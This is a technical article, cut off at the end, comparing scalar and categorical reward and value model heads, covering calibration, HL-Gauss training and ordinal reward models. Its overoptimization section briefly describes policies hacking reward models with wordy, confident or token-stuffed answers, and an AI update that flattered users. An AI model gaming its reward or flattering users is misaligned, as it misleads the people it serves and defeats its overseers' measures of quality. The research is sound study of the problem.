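# Discretized and scalar reward models: effects on calibration and overoptimization

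## What reward models and value models output

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a finished response and scores how good the response is. People can't grade the millions of responses used in training a language model, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and use it to grade the rest. Training a language model with these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some versions of RLHF add a value model, or critic, which predicts the reward from a partly written response.

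Most reward models and value models output a single number. Others assign probabilities to a fixed set of score bins, as an image classifier does to labels, and use the probability-weighted average of the bins as the score. This choice of final layer may affect how reliable the scores are and how badly training goes wrong when they are wrong.

### The training loop

In one step of RLHF, the policy (the language model being trained) writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats, often over thousands of batches or more, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

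A response is "well-scored" if its reward is higher than usual for that prompt. A reward of 0.7 is good if the policy normally gets 0.5, but bad if it normally gets 0.9. So the algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward to get the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a value model, which predicts at every token (a word or piece of a word) the reward still to come. This requires keeping another large network in memory, but it gives each token its own baseline.

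In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each answer, so training needs no reward model but can still use a value model. Suppose the program awards 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, and the value model predicts 0.6 halfway through a solution. In the simplest setting, the advantage is the final reward minus that prediction, so it is +0.4 if the solution ends correctly and −0.6 if it fails. If the real chance of success was 0.3, the advantages should have been +0.7 and −0.3, so the penalty for failure is twice as large as it should be and the reward for success is too small. *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of critics (value models) for language models, bases much of its argument on the way a badly calibrated critic distorts policy updates like this.

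Most RLHF runs also charge the policy for drifting away from where it started. The reward that the optimizer actually sees is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. If training has made a response 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the log term is about 3.0, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 0.3 of its reward. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations used such a penalty as of 2026, although many reasoning runs with verifiable rewards turn it off.

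### One number: the scalar head

Engineers usually build a reward model from a language model. They replace the part that predicts the next token with a small final layer called a head. The network condenses the prompt and response into a vector $\mathbf{h}$ with thousands of entries, and a scalar head computes an unbounded score, $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b$, which is a weighted sum of those entries plus a constant.

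Two loss functions dominate the training of scalar heads. The usual one for reward models comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. If the network scores response A at $r_A$ and response B at $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

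Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With scores of 1.3 for A and 0.4 for B, the model gives A a 71% chance of being picked. The loss is 0.34 if the rater picked A and 1.24 if the rater picked B. In the second case, training pulls the scores towards each other.

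The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so, as Lambert points out, the data cannot determine a zero point. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt's scores can shift by a different amount without affecting the loss. A score of 1.3 on one prompt therefore does not necessarily indicate a better response than 0.4 on another, and a negative score does not necessarily indicate a bad one. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The reward model Skywork V1 scored "Novak Djokovic" at −1.3 and "Hsieh Su-wei" at −8.2, though both answers are correct (Hsieh won the women's doubles). A second reward model, ArmoRM, scored them at 0.084 and 0.042. The scale of the scores also matters. Unless the training code rescales rewards first,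 a KL penalty of 0.3 is small relative to Skywork's gap of 6.9 but much larger than ArmoRM's gap of 0.042.

For value models, the standard loss is squared error, $(V - y)^2$, where $V$ is the prediction and $y$ is the reward eventually received. The target is a number in definite units, so the output has a fixed zero point. The prediction that minimizes average squared error is the mean outcome. If 30% of solutions that begin a given way end correctly, the best possible output is 0.3. A scalar head with this loss is therefore trained toward the right quantity. *Start Classifying* accepts this, but argues for classification on the grounds that networks trained with squared error don't learn that quantity well enough in practice.

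### A distribution over bins: the categorical head

A categorical head has $m$ outputs where the scalar head has one. Each output, a logit, belongs to a bin with a fixed score $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell_i$ into probabilities that sum to one, and the expected score is the average of the bin scores under those probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad \hat{V} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i z_i$$

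Take the response that scored 1.3 under the scalar head, and suppose a categorical reward model with five bins reads it too. Its output might look like this:

| Bin score | Logit | Probability | Score × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.076 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.207 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.563 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.63 |

The last column adds up to an expected score of 3.68. The expected score always stays between 1 and 5, whatever the policy writes, whereas the scalar head could in principle output 50. The table also shows how the probability is spread across the bins, which the expected score leaves out. A response with probability 0.33 on bin 1 and 0.67 on bin 5 has the same expected score, although its distribution suggests that it is either terrible or excellent. If the training code passes on only the average, the policy receives the same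 reward for both responses.

Heads vary considerably in practice. The critic in *Start Classifying* has 101 bins, and its training target spreads each observed return over neighbouring bins, which is one of several possible encodings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the probabilities that the language model already assigns to the digits 1 to 9, rescaled to sum to one, so it needs no new head. Process reward models, which grade a chain of reasoning step by step, often have a categorical head with three classes for incorrect, neutral and correct steps.

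Dividing scores into bins does not automatically give them an absolute meaning. If a nine-bin model is trained only on which of two responses won, its loss rewards scoring the winner above the loser, and very little links a score of 7 to "good" beyond any associations the language model already has with the digit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds separate labels of good, normal and bad for this reason.

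### Three things called discretization

The word "discretization" covers three practices in this literature, and a finding about one need not carry over to the others.

Raters may supply discrete labels, such as grades from 1 to 5, or "slightly better" and "significantly better". These labels don't restrict the model's output to discrete values, and a scalar head trained on them can still output 1.3. Developers often discard the grades, and Lambert describes the most common practice as keeping only which response was preferred. Meta's Llama 2 team used the gap between grades as a margin in the Bradley-Terry loss, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements. Graded labels affect how a model learns scores from people and how much disagreement the data contain.

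A categorical head puts the bins inside the network, but the reward becomes continuous again once software averages them. Two responses with expected scores of 3.68 and 3.61 get different rewards, so the optimizer will push the policy from the second towards the first, just as it would with a scalar head. A categorical head does not require graded labels, since *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains its basic model on plain pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Using a categorical head raises the questions of whether its probabilities are better calibrated, whether the width of its distribution measures uncertainty, and whether its bounded range limits the damage from overoptimization. It also raises the question of how clearly the output reflects an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the text or to the network's internal activations.

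The remaining practice groups the network's scores after it outputs them, without changing the network. In this report, "discretized reward" means only this kind of reward. Viswanathan and colleagues take the continuous scores for a batch of responses, cluster those too close to tell apart, and give each cluster an integer according to its rank. Scores of 3.68, 3.61 and 1.90 might become 1, 1 and 0, so the policy would gain nothing by moving from 3.61 to 3.68. The aim is to reduce reward hacking by reducing oversensitivity, which means giving different scores to equally good responses. They call reward models that learn from ordinal labels "structurally identical" to discretized ones, which is fair for models that output only a level but wrong for those that learn from graded labels and output a continuous score.

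### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its predictions match what happens on average. Raters should pick A in about 71% of the pairs where a Bradley-Terry model gives A a 71% chance. About three in ten of the half-finished solutions that a value model puts at 0.3 should succeed. A single Bradley-Terry score, such as 1.3, can't be tested this way because it doesn't correspond to any event.

Two measures recur. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into $K$ groups of similar size in probability, compares the average prediction with the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group $k$ by its number of members $n_k$:

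$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl\lvert \bar{p}_k - \bar{y}_k \bigr\rvert$$

(Papers call these groups bins too. They have nothing to do with the bins of a categorical head, and one can compute the ECE of a scalar critic just as well.)

Suppose the critic scores ten half-finished solutions. It gives five of them 0.9, and three of those succeed. It gives the other five 0.2, and one of those succeeds. The squared errors in the first group are 0.01 three times and 0.81 twice, totaling 1.65. In the second group they are 0.64 once and 0.04 four times, totaling 0.80. The Brier score is (1.65 + 0.80) / 10 = 0.245. For the ECE, the gap between the predicted and actual success rates is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the first group and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 in the second. Each group holds half the solutions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 ×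 0 = 0.15.

A critic that predicts 0.4 for all ten solutions would have an ECE of zero, because four of them succeed, but it could not tell a promising solution from a hopeless one. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly better than the first critic's. If the first critic had predicted 0.6 where it predicted 0.9, it would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.20. A useless model can therefore have a low ECE. The Brier score is the safer of the two to read alone because it also penalizes failure to separate good cases from bad.

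ECE figures from different papers rarely measure the same thing. *Start Classifying* compares a critic's predictions with success rates from 256 continuations of each partial solution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* merges nine ratings into bad, normal and good, then compares these three categories with labels that GPT-4o and humans verified.

### Overoptimization and reward hacking

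A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and optimization will exploit the differences between the two. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the modelled reward while true quality stalls or falls. It often happens through reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward through flaws in the reward model rather than through better responses. Lambert's examples are wordy, confident answers that are unhelpful, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because they raise the score. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy can also score highly on new prompts, because the reward model's scores are themselves flawed.

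In April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of a course on the subject that the training run had looked good on OpenAI's own metrics.

Researchers studying overoptimization need to measure true quality constantly, and human raters are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) replaces the humans with a "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a proxy reward model, and the researchers then train the policy against the proxy and track the gold score to see when it starts to fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reused this design with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of at most 1.3 billion, and in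 some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The design makes overoptimization measurable, but the standard of true quality is itself a neural network.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The flipped labels represent aleatoric uncertainty, which is real variation in the labels or outcomes. Coste and colleagues use the estimate that human annotators often disagree on around 25% of comparisons. If half of all raters like a joke and half find it offensive, collecting more ratings won't remove the disagreement.

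Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would remove. A reward model that has seen almost no legal questions may score a legal answer more or less at random, and a few thousand labelled examples would fix this. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty by checking whether slightly different networks give similar scores. Coste and colleagues train five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and treat the variance of their scores as a warning. Viswanathan and colleagues use less compute by running a single network several times with random parts switched off (dropout), though they note that this is inexact for reward models trained without dropout. Both methods work with scalar heads. A categorical head outputs a distribution in a single pass, but if it puts probability 0.33 on bin 1 and 0.67 on bin 5, the cause could be that raters disagreed about such responses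 or that the network has hardly ever seen any like it.

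## Training a value model to classify instead of regress

A scalar head trained with squared error can use a reward of 1 or 0 directly as its target. A categorical head needs a target probability for every bin, so engineers convert each reward into a distribution over the bins and train the network to predict that distribution, as in classification.

### From a number to a cross-entropy loss

The designer first picks a range and cuts it into bins, usually of equal width. With a range of 0 to 1 and five bins, each bin is 0.2 wide and the centres are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose the target is 0.62. (Fractional targets are common even when the final reward is 0 or 1, because many algorithms build the target partly from the critic's own later predictions.)

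The crudest encoding is one-hot, which puts all the probability on the bin that contains the target. Here that is the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, so 0.62 turns into 0.7, and so would 0.78. Two-hot avoids the rounding by splitting the probability between the two nearest centres, $z_i$ below the target $y$ and $z_{i+1}$ above it:

$$q_{i+1} = \frac{y - z_i}{z_{i+1} - z_i}, \qquad q_i = 1 - q_{i+1}$$

The target of 0.62 is 0.12 above the bin centre at 0.5, and the centres are 0.2 apart, so the bin at 0.7 gets a weight of 0.6 and the bin at 0.5 gets 0.4. The weighted average is exactly 0.62. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) prints the formula with the two weights swapped, which would give 0.58.

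HL-Gauss comes from Imani and White (2018), in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*. It centres a bell curve on the target and gives each bin the area of the curve above it:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_i - y}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a_i - y}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the edges of bin $i$, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the width of the curve. $Z$ is the share of the curve that falls inside the range, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Farebrother and colleagues set $\sigma$ to three quarters of a bin's width by default, which is 0.15 in this example.

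| Bin centre | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.620 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.003 | 0.069 | 0.378 | 0.440 | 0.110 | 0.617 |

The network then trains on the cross-entropy between the target probabilities $q_i$ and its own probabilities $p_i$:

$$L = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

Suppose the value model currently outputs probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.15. Its loss against the HL-Gauss target is 1.23. A perfect match would still give a loss of 1.17, the entropy of the target, so only the remaining 0.06 measures error. The model's expected score is 0.60 and the target score is 0.62, but the loss is computed from the two sets of probabilities rather than from these scores. If the probabilities match, their averages match too.

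### Truncation and the choice of range

The HL-Gauss target averages 0.617 because about 0.6% of the bell curve lies above 1, where there are no bins. Rescaling by $Z$ moves that share back inside the range, which lowers the average. One extra bin above 1 would restore the average to 0.620. The bins also introduce a rounding error. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* that this error is at most half a bin. It is largest when the target is one-hot, with all its probability in a single bin, and practically vanishes when the curve is about as wide as a bin.

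Truncation matters more at the edges of the range, where rewards of 0 and 1 sit. With five bins, a target of 1 loses half its curve and averages 0.86, while a target of 0 averages 0.14. A critic that fitted these targets perfectly would predict 0.36 for a solution with a 30% chance of success. Using 101 bins, with the same ratio of curve width to bin width, reduces the shift at each edge to about 0.007. Extending the range past the data removes nearly all of the shift. Imani and colleagues recommend 100 bins, a curve two bins wide and a margin of three curve widths on each side, which leaves 88 bins for the data. In their tests on four datasets, results hardly changed with more than 30 bins, or with curves between half a bin and four bins wide.

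Those tests assumed that the range of the targets was known, but in reinforcement learning it often isn't. If the range stops at 1 and returns reach 1.4, the expected score can't exceed 1, and a policy that improves from 1.1 to 1.4 gets almost no credit. If the range is far too wide, nearly all the targets land in a few bins, and small differences between them barely change the target probabilities. The problem is worst when values span several orders of magnitude. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) reports this problem when using HL-Gauss to train an agent for branch and bound, a method for solving optimization problems by dividing them into smaller ones. Imani and colleagues give the example of predicting an online video's view count. Covering viral videos requires either an enormous output layer or bins too coarse for ordinary videos, and a lower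 ceiling would truncate the viral videos' counts.

One response is to learn the range during training. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) makes the two endpoints learnable, penalizes wide ranges, and adds a second penalty that grows when too much of the bell curve falls outside the range. Without the width penalty, the range grew without limit, because a single bin wide enough to hold every target brings the loss to zero even if the network has learned nothing.

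Chang and colleagues justify narrow ranges with an inequality from Imani and colleagues. If $D$ is the part of the loss above its minimum and $M$ is the largest absolute value in the range, the squared gap between the target's average and the expected score is at most

$$4M^2 \min\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}D,\; 1 - e^{-D}\right)$$

In the five-bin example, $D$ is 0.06 and $M$ is 1, so the limit is about 0.12, roughly 400 times the actual squared gap of 0.0003. Such a loose limit is a weak reason to prefer one range over another, and the practical argument about resolution is more convincing.

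### C51, the histogram loss and MuZero

In games and robotics, rewards arrive during an episode, and algorithms usually learn before it ends. They do this by bootstrapping, where the target for the current state is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the predicted value of the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos brought the categorical head into this setting in 2017 with C51, named after its 51 bins. C51 learns the whole distribution of returns, whereas HL-Gauss and two-hot use the bins only to learn the mean.

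For example, suppose the critic predicts that the next state's return is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the reward is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.8. C51 multiplies each bin's value by $\gamma$ and adds the reward, so 0.1 becomes 0.18 and 0.9 becomes 0.82. It then splits each half of the probability between the two nearest bins, as two-hot does, which gives a target of 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.3 over the five bins. HL-Gauss first averages the next state's prediction to get 0.5, then computes a target value of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The bell curve around that value gives 0.02, 0.23, 0.50, 0.23 and 0.02. Both targets average 0.5, but only C51's keeps the split between good and bad outcomes. HL-Gauss's target peaks at 0.5, a return that never occurs in this example.

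The contrast depends on whether the targets are bootstrapped. If they are finished outcomes instead, an HL-Gauss critic is trained toward a bell curve centered at 1 after each success and at 0 after each failure. Imani and colleagues prove that the best prediction is the true distribution of outcomes, blurred by the bell curve. For a state with a 30% chance of success, the critic should put roughly 30% of its probability near 1 and 70% near 0, even though its designers only wanted the mean.

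C51 agents choose actions using only the mean of their predicted distribution, yet they did better than agents trained to predict only the mean. One conjecture was that predicting a distribution is harder and forces the network to learn better internal features. Imani and White moved the question from reinforcement learning to ordinary regression, where the targets are fixed and it is easier to vary one thing at a time. Their general method, the histogram loss, includes one-hot and HL-Gauss as special cases.

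In the extended 2024 study, the clearest gain came from predicting the position of a CT scan slice on a scale of 0 to 100. The average absolute error on new data was 0.176 when training with squared error, 0.098 with HL-Gauss, 0.103 with two-hot and 0.335 with one-hot. But the root mean squared error was about the same for squared error (0.267) and HL-Gauss (0.274), given the spread between runs. HL-Gauss had lower absolute error than squared error training on all four datasets, but clearly improved the root mean squared error on only one, a bike rental dataset. This matters for value models because they should predict the mean outcome, which is the prediction that minimizes squared error.

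MuZero (2020), which plans with a learned model to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, trained its value predictions with two-hot targets. Several later papers copied this method. According to Farebrother and colleagues, none of them tested whether it helped, and some relied on folk wisdom.

### "Stop Regressing"

Farebrother and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran the first large test of the loss itself in reinforcement learning. Language models and image classifiers, which train with cross-entropy, improve as they grow, but value networks trained with squared error often got worse. The researchers wanted to know whether the loss explained the difference.

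Their basic experiment used DQN, an algorithm that predicts the value of each action and usually takes the best one. They trained it on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each, with five random seeds per game, and compared squared error, two-hot, C51 and HL-Gauss. HL-Gauss did best, followed by C51, squared error and two-hot. HL-Gauss beat squared error on about three quarters of the games, and by at least 10% on half of them. Since HL-Gauss beat C51 without learning the distribution of returns, C51's advantage over squared error probably came more from cross-entropy than from learning the distribution. However, the C51 and two-hot agents also had a learning rate of 0.00025, four times that of the squared-error agent.

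The gains held up or grew with larger networks. On 20 Atari games, with networks that contained one to eight copies of a large layer, HL-Gauss scored about 30% higher than squared error regardless of the number of copies. Another experiment trained each agent on either 63 variants of *Asteroids* or 29 variants of *Space Invaders*, with networks of up to 44 million parameters. On *Asteroids*, squared error got much worse beyond a medium-sized network, while HL-Gauss improved slightly. When one network of up to 80 million parameters learned 40 games from recorded play, HL-Gauss beat the best earlier result by about 45%, but the compute required limited this experiment to one seed per configuration.

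Outside Atari, a transformer with 125 million parameters learned the word game Wordle from recorded games and did about 40% better with HL-Gauss. In robotics, a 60-million-parameter transformer controlled a simulated arm that had to grasp and lift 17 kitchen objects on a cluttered counter. It trained on 500,000 recorded attempts, many of them failures, and its peak performance was 67% higher with HL-Gauss. The chess experiment is less relevant because the transformer learned to imitate the Stockfish engine's evaluations, which were fixed targets, and because the comparison was between HL-Gauss and one-hot.

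### Replications, failures and later uses

Farebrother and colleagues called cross-entropy a "drop-in" replacement for squared error. Tarasov, Brilliantov and Kharlapenko (2024) tested this claim in *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They swapped the loss in three algorithms that learn control from recorded data and kept nearly everything else the same. The tasks were simulated walking and running (Gym-MuJoCo), steering a four-legged robot through mazes (AntMaze) and manipulating objects with a robotic hand (Adroit). The table gives average scores with squared error and with HL-Gauss, where higher is better.

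| Tasks | ReBRAC | IQL | LB-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-MuJoCo | 81.2 → 80.6 | 74.1 → 61.6 | 74.9 → 57.8 |
| AntMaze | 76.8 → 89.4 | 60.8 → 16.5 | 3.0 → 6.8 |
| Adroit | 58.6 → 57.8 | 37.1 → 50.3 | 31.6 → 20.4 |

ReBRAC's value estimates previously diverged on some mazes, and the new loss stopped this. But the HL-Gauss runs on the mazes also used larger batches, which the instability had previously ruled out, so part of the gain from 76.8 to 89.4 may come from the batches. With the new loss, IQL collapsed on the same mazes, and tuning the bins and the curve width raised its score to only 17.0. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that ReBRAC works with the new loss because it relies mainly on keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, whereas IQL and LB-SAC depend more on the value function. IQL also trains two linked value networks, and the researchers changed the loss in only one of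 them. The collapse is therefore weak evidence against classification in general, but it is good evidence that the loss can't always be replaced without other changes.

Their other results suggest that the range was often a problem. They had set it from the lowest and highest returns in the data, but widening it often helped considerably, and narrowing it sometimes helped. They also found no consistent scaling benefit from adding layers to plain feedforward networks, possibly because these lack the shortcut connections that make the deep networks in *Stop Regressing* trainable.

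In supervised learning, too, the benefit depends on the architecture. Imani and colleagues predicted the oil temperature of electricity transformers from past readings. HL-Gauss usually helped recurrent networks, but on one of the four datasets it raised a simple linear model's squared error from 0.071 with the standard loss to 0.383. With Transformer networks, the two losses mostly performed about equally, though HL-Gauss was clearly worse in one case.

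In the most careful recent test in continuous control, Chang and colleagues added HL-Gauss to TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and trained it on 11 simulated bodies and tasks, with ten seeds and three million steps each. They compared a version with a fixed range, which had 128 bins between −100 and 100, each about 1.6 wide, with a version that learned its range during training. The learned range matched the fixed one on most tasks and did substantially better on some of the humanoid tasks. On two tasks, turning an object with a finger and standing on one leg, neither version improved significantly on squared error, and some runs were worse. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, because both versions use it. But the fixed version improved on the finger task when they gave it the range learned in training, so the range may be partly responsible there. On other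 tasks, no fixed range worked as well as one that widened as the policy improved.

New algorithms still use the loss. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) trains its critic with HL-Gauss and suggests that cross-entropy may help because it is scale-invariant. Multiplying every reward and the range by ten leaves the HL-Gauss loss unchanged but multiplies squared error by a hundred. The algorithm also uses layer normalization and an auxiliary training task to stabilize the critic, so its overall performance is weak evidence about the loss. For language models, *Start Classifying* reports better critics and better final accuracy with HL-Gauss.

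### The gradient that reaches the network

Why would a roundabout way of learning the mean work better than the direct one? One answer concerns the gradient, the signal that tells each layer how to change. *Start Classifying* compares the gradients that the two losses send to the last hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, which everything below the head has to learn from. For a scalar head with weights $\mathbf{w}$, and for a categorical head whose bins have weights $\mathbf{w}_1$ to $\mathbf{w}_m$, they are

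$$\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} L_{\text{squared}} = 2(V - y)\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (p_i - q_i)\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

The earlier prediction had an expected score of 0.60 and a target of 0.62. A scalar head with the same output would backpropagate −0.04 $\mathbf{w}$, while the categorical head backpropagates 0.047 $\mathbf{w}_1$ + 0.031 $\mathbf{w}_2$ − 0.078 $\mathbf{w}_3$ − 0.040 $\mathbf{w}_4$ + 0.040 $\mathbf{w}_5$.

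The absolute values of the classifier's five coefficients add up to at most 2, however large the rewards are. The squared-error coefficient grows with the error, so a prediction of 5 and a target of 30 give −50, and one surprising episode can overwrite a lot of earlier learning. This is a good argument for classification in games with large or unpredictable scores. It is much weaker when rewards are 0 or 1, because the squared-error coefficient also stays between −2 and 2 as long as predictions stay between 0 and 1.

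Measurements suggest that the steadiness of the gradients matters more than their size. In Imani and White's CT experiment, with targets rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the median gradient norm in the last layer was 0.0014 for squared error, 0.0305 for HL-Gauss and 0.0640 for one-hot. Squared error had the smallest median, but its gradients were by far the most erratic, and it trained more slowly. Clipping its largest gradients reduced the test error from 0.176 to 0.148 in the 2024 study, so erratic gradients explain some, but less than half, of the gap to HL-Gauss's 0.098.

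The two heads also differ in the direction of the gradient they pass to $\mathbf{h}$. For any one example, the scalar head's gradient is a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ and vanishes once the prediction is right. The categorical head's gradient combines several directions and persists until the whole distribution matches. With probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.35, for instance, the expected score is already 0.62, but the cross-entropy gradient is far from zero. *Start Classifying* warns against reading too much into this difference, because it describes a single example at a single layer, and updates from many examples can still move the network in many directions. Its one-hot critic had as many outputs as its HL-Gauss critic but still gave lower average accuracy than squared error.

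### Bounded outputs, smoothing and richer features

The softmax confines the expected score to the range, which might stabilize training by itself. Farebrother and colleagues tested this by keeping the categorical head but training its expected score with squared error. They saw no gain on Atari, with either live play or recorded data. On the CT data, the same combination lowered the error from 0.176 to 0.122, which was still higher than with HL-Gauss. The benefit in reinforcement learning therefore seems to require cross-entropy.

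The choice of target affects both rounding error and smoothing, and their effects are easy to confuse. One-hot fails largely because it rounds. On the CT data, two-hot removes the rounding and recovers nearly all of the gap between one-hot and HL-Gauss, leaving little for smoothing to explain. On Atari, two-hot also has no rounding error, yet it lost to squared error while HL-Gauss won, so smoothing must help there in some other way. Farebrother and colleagues varied the curve width and the number of bins on 13 games. Many widths beat two-hot, and the best width, measured in units of value, stayed about the same whether there were 21 bins or 201. This is probably because nearby values are similar, and a bell curve lets the network learn about 0.6 from an example of 0.62. Discouraging overconfidence would not obviously explain the stable width by itself. Spreading some probability evenly over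 all bins, which ignores the similarity between nearby values, made predictions worse on all four of Imani and colleagues' datasets. It also moves every target's average towards the middle of the range.

Evidence conflicts on whether HL-Gauss learns richer features. Imani and White froze the features of a network trained with HL-Gauss and fitted a new scalar head with squared error. In the 2024 version of the experiment, the new head's error was 2.54, against 0.176 for a network trained normally, although it should have benefited if the features were better in general. With frozen random features, the error was 2.73 for HL-Gauss and 9.31 for the squared-error loss, so HL-Gauss did better even when neither loss could shape the features. Adding histogram prediction as a side task to a squared-error network didn't help either.

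Part of HL-Gauss's lead in the test with random features could come from its more flexible head. A scalar head on frozen features can only compute a weighted sum, whereas a softmax over 100 bins can compute a nonlinear function of the same features. The failure of the side task is stronger evidence than this test, because that network predicted with a scalar head throughout.

Farebrother and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on Atari. They froze the features of fully trained agents and trained a new linear layer on top of them to play from scratch. Features from cross-entropy training gave better results, and HL-Gauss features gave the best. Both findings can be true, because regression targets are fixed and the features only have to fit them once. In reinforcement learning, the targets change whenever the policy or the critic changes, and a network whose features have specialized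 too early can lose the ability to fit new ones.

### Noisy and shifting targets

Several experiments in *Stop Regressing* support this account. In a toy task, a network had to predict numbers from images while the experimenters raised all the targets by 8 every 5,000 steps, from an offset of 0 up to 32. The squared-error network gradually lost its ability to fit new targets quickly, but the classifiers didn't. This comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because their bins covered −40 to 40 from the start, which included every later target. A more realistic test trained agents on recorded Atari games in two ways. HL-Gauss had a clear lead when the target used the action that the current network rated highest. Most of that lead disappeared when the target used the recorded action, so that the network was evaluating one fixed policy.

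The advantage of HL-Gauss over squared error also seems to depend on noise. When Farebrother and colleagues added random amounts to the recorded rewards, HL-Gauss deteriorated more slowly than squared error as the noise increased. The two losses performed about equally when they switched off "sticky actions", a standard setting that makes Atari unpredictable by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. (One figure caption has this result reversed, but the main experiment had sticky actions on, and HL-Gauss clearly outperformed squared error there.) In regression, Imani and colleagues replaced some training targets with random numbers and found that HL-Gauss held up better than squared error but worse than absolute error, a simpler loss that needs no bins.

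Classification keeps some of its advantage when the target doesn't move, so a moving target can't be the whole explanation. Imani and colleagues computed the actual returns of a fixed, already trained agent on 55 Atari games and trained networks to predict them. HL-Gauss was more accurate on most games, with very strong evidence for absolute error (p < 0.00001) but only moderate evidence for root mean squared error (p = 0.03).

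## Learning scores in bins from human comparisons

Two-hot, HL-Gauss and C51 all convert a number, such as a reward of 1 or a return of 0.62, into target probabilities. Human comparisons don't provide such a number. A rater who prefers response A to response B gives the same label whether they think A is excellent and B is good, or A is poor and B is worse.

One way to train a categorical reward head on human comparisons is to convert each distribution over bins into an expected score. Suppose the head has three bins, worth 1, 2 and 3, and gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the rejected one. The expected scores are 2.5 and 1.9. The Bradley-Terry loss can use these like any two scalar scores, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the chosen response is σ(2.5 − 1.9), or about 65%. Because the loss depends only on the two averages,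 the comparisons don't constrain the spread of either distribution.

### The probability of a higher draw

The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), the subject of *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, uses every bin. It treats the quality of a response as a random score. The probability that a rater prefers the chosen response is the probability that a score drawn for it is strictly higher than a score drawn independently for the rejected one:

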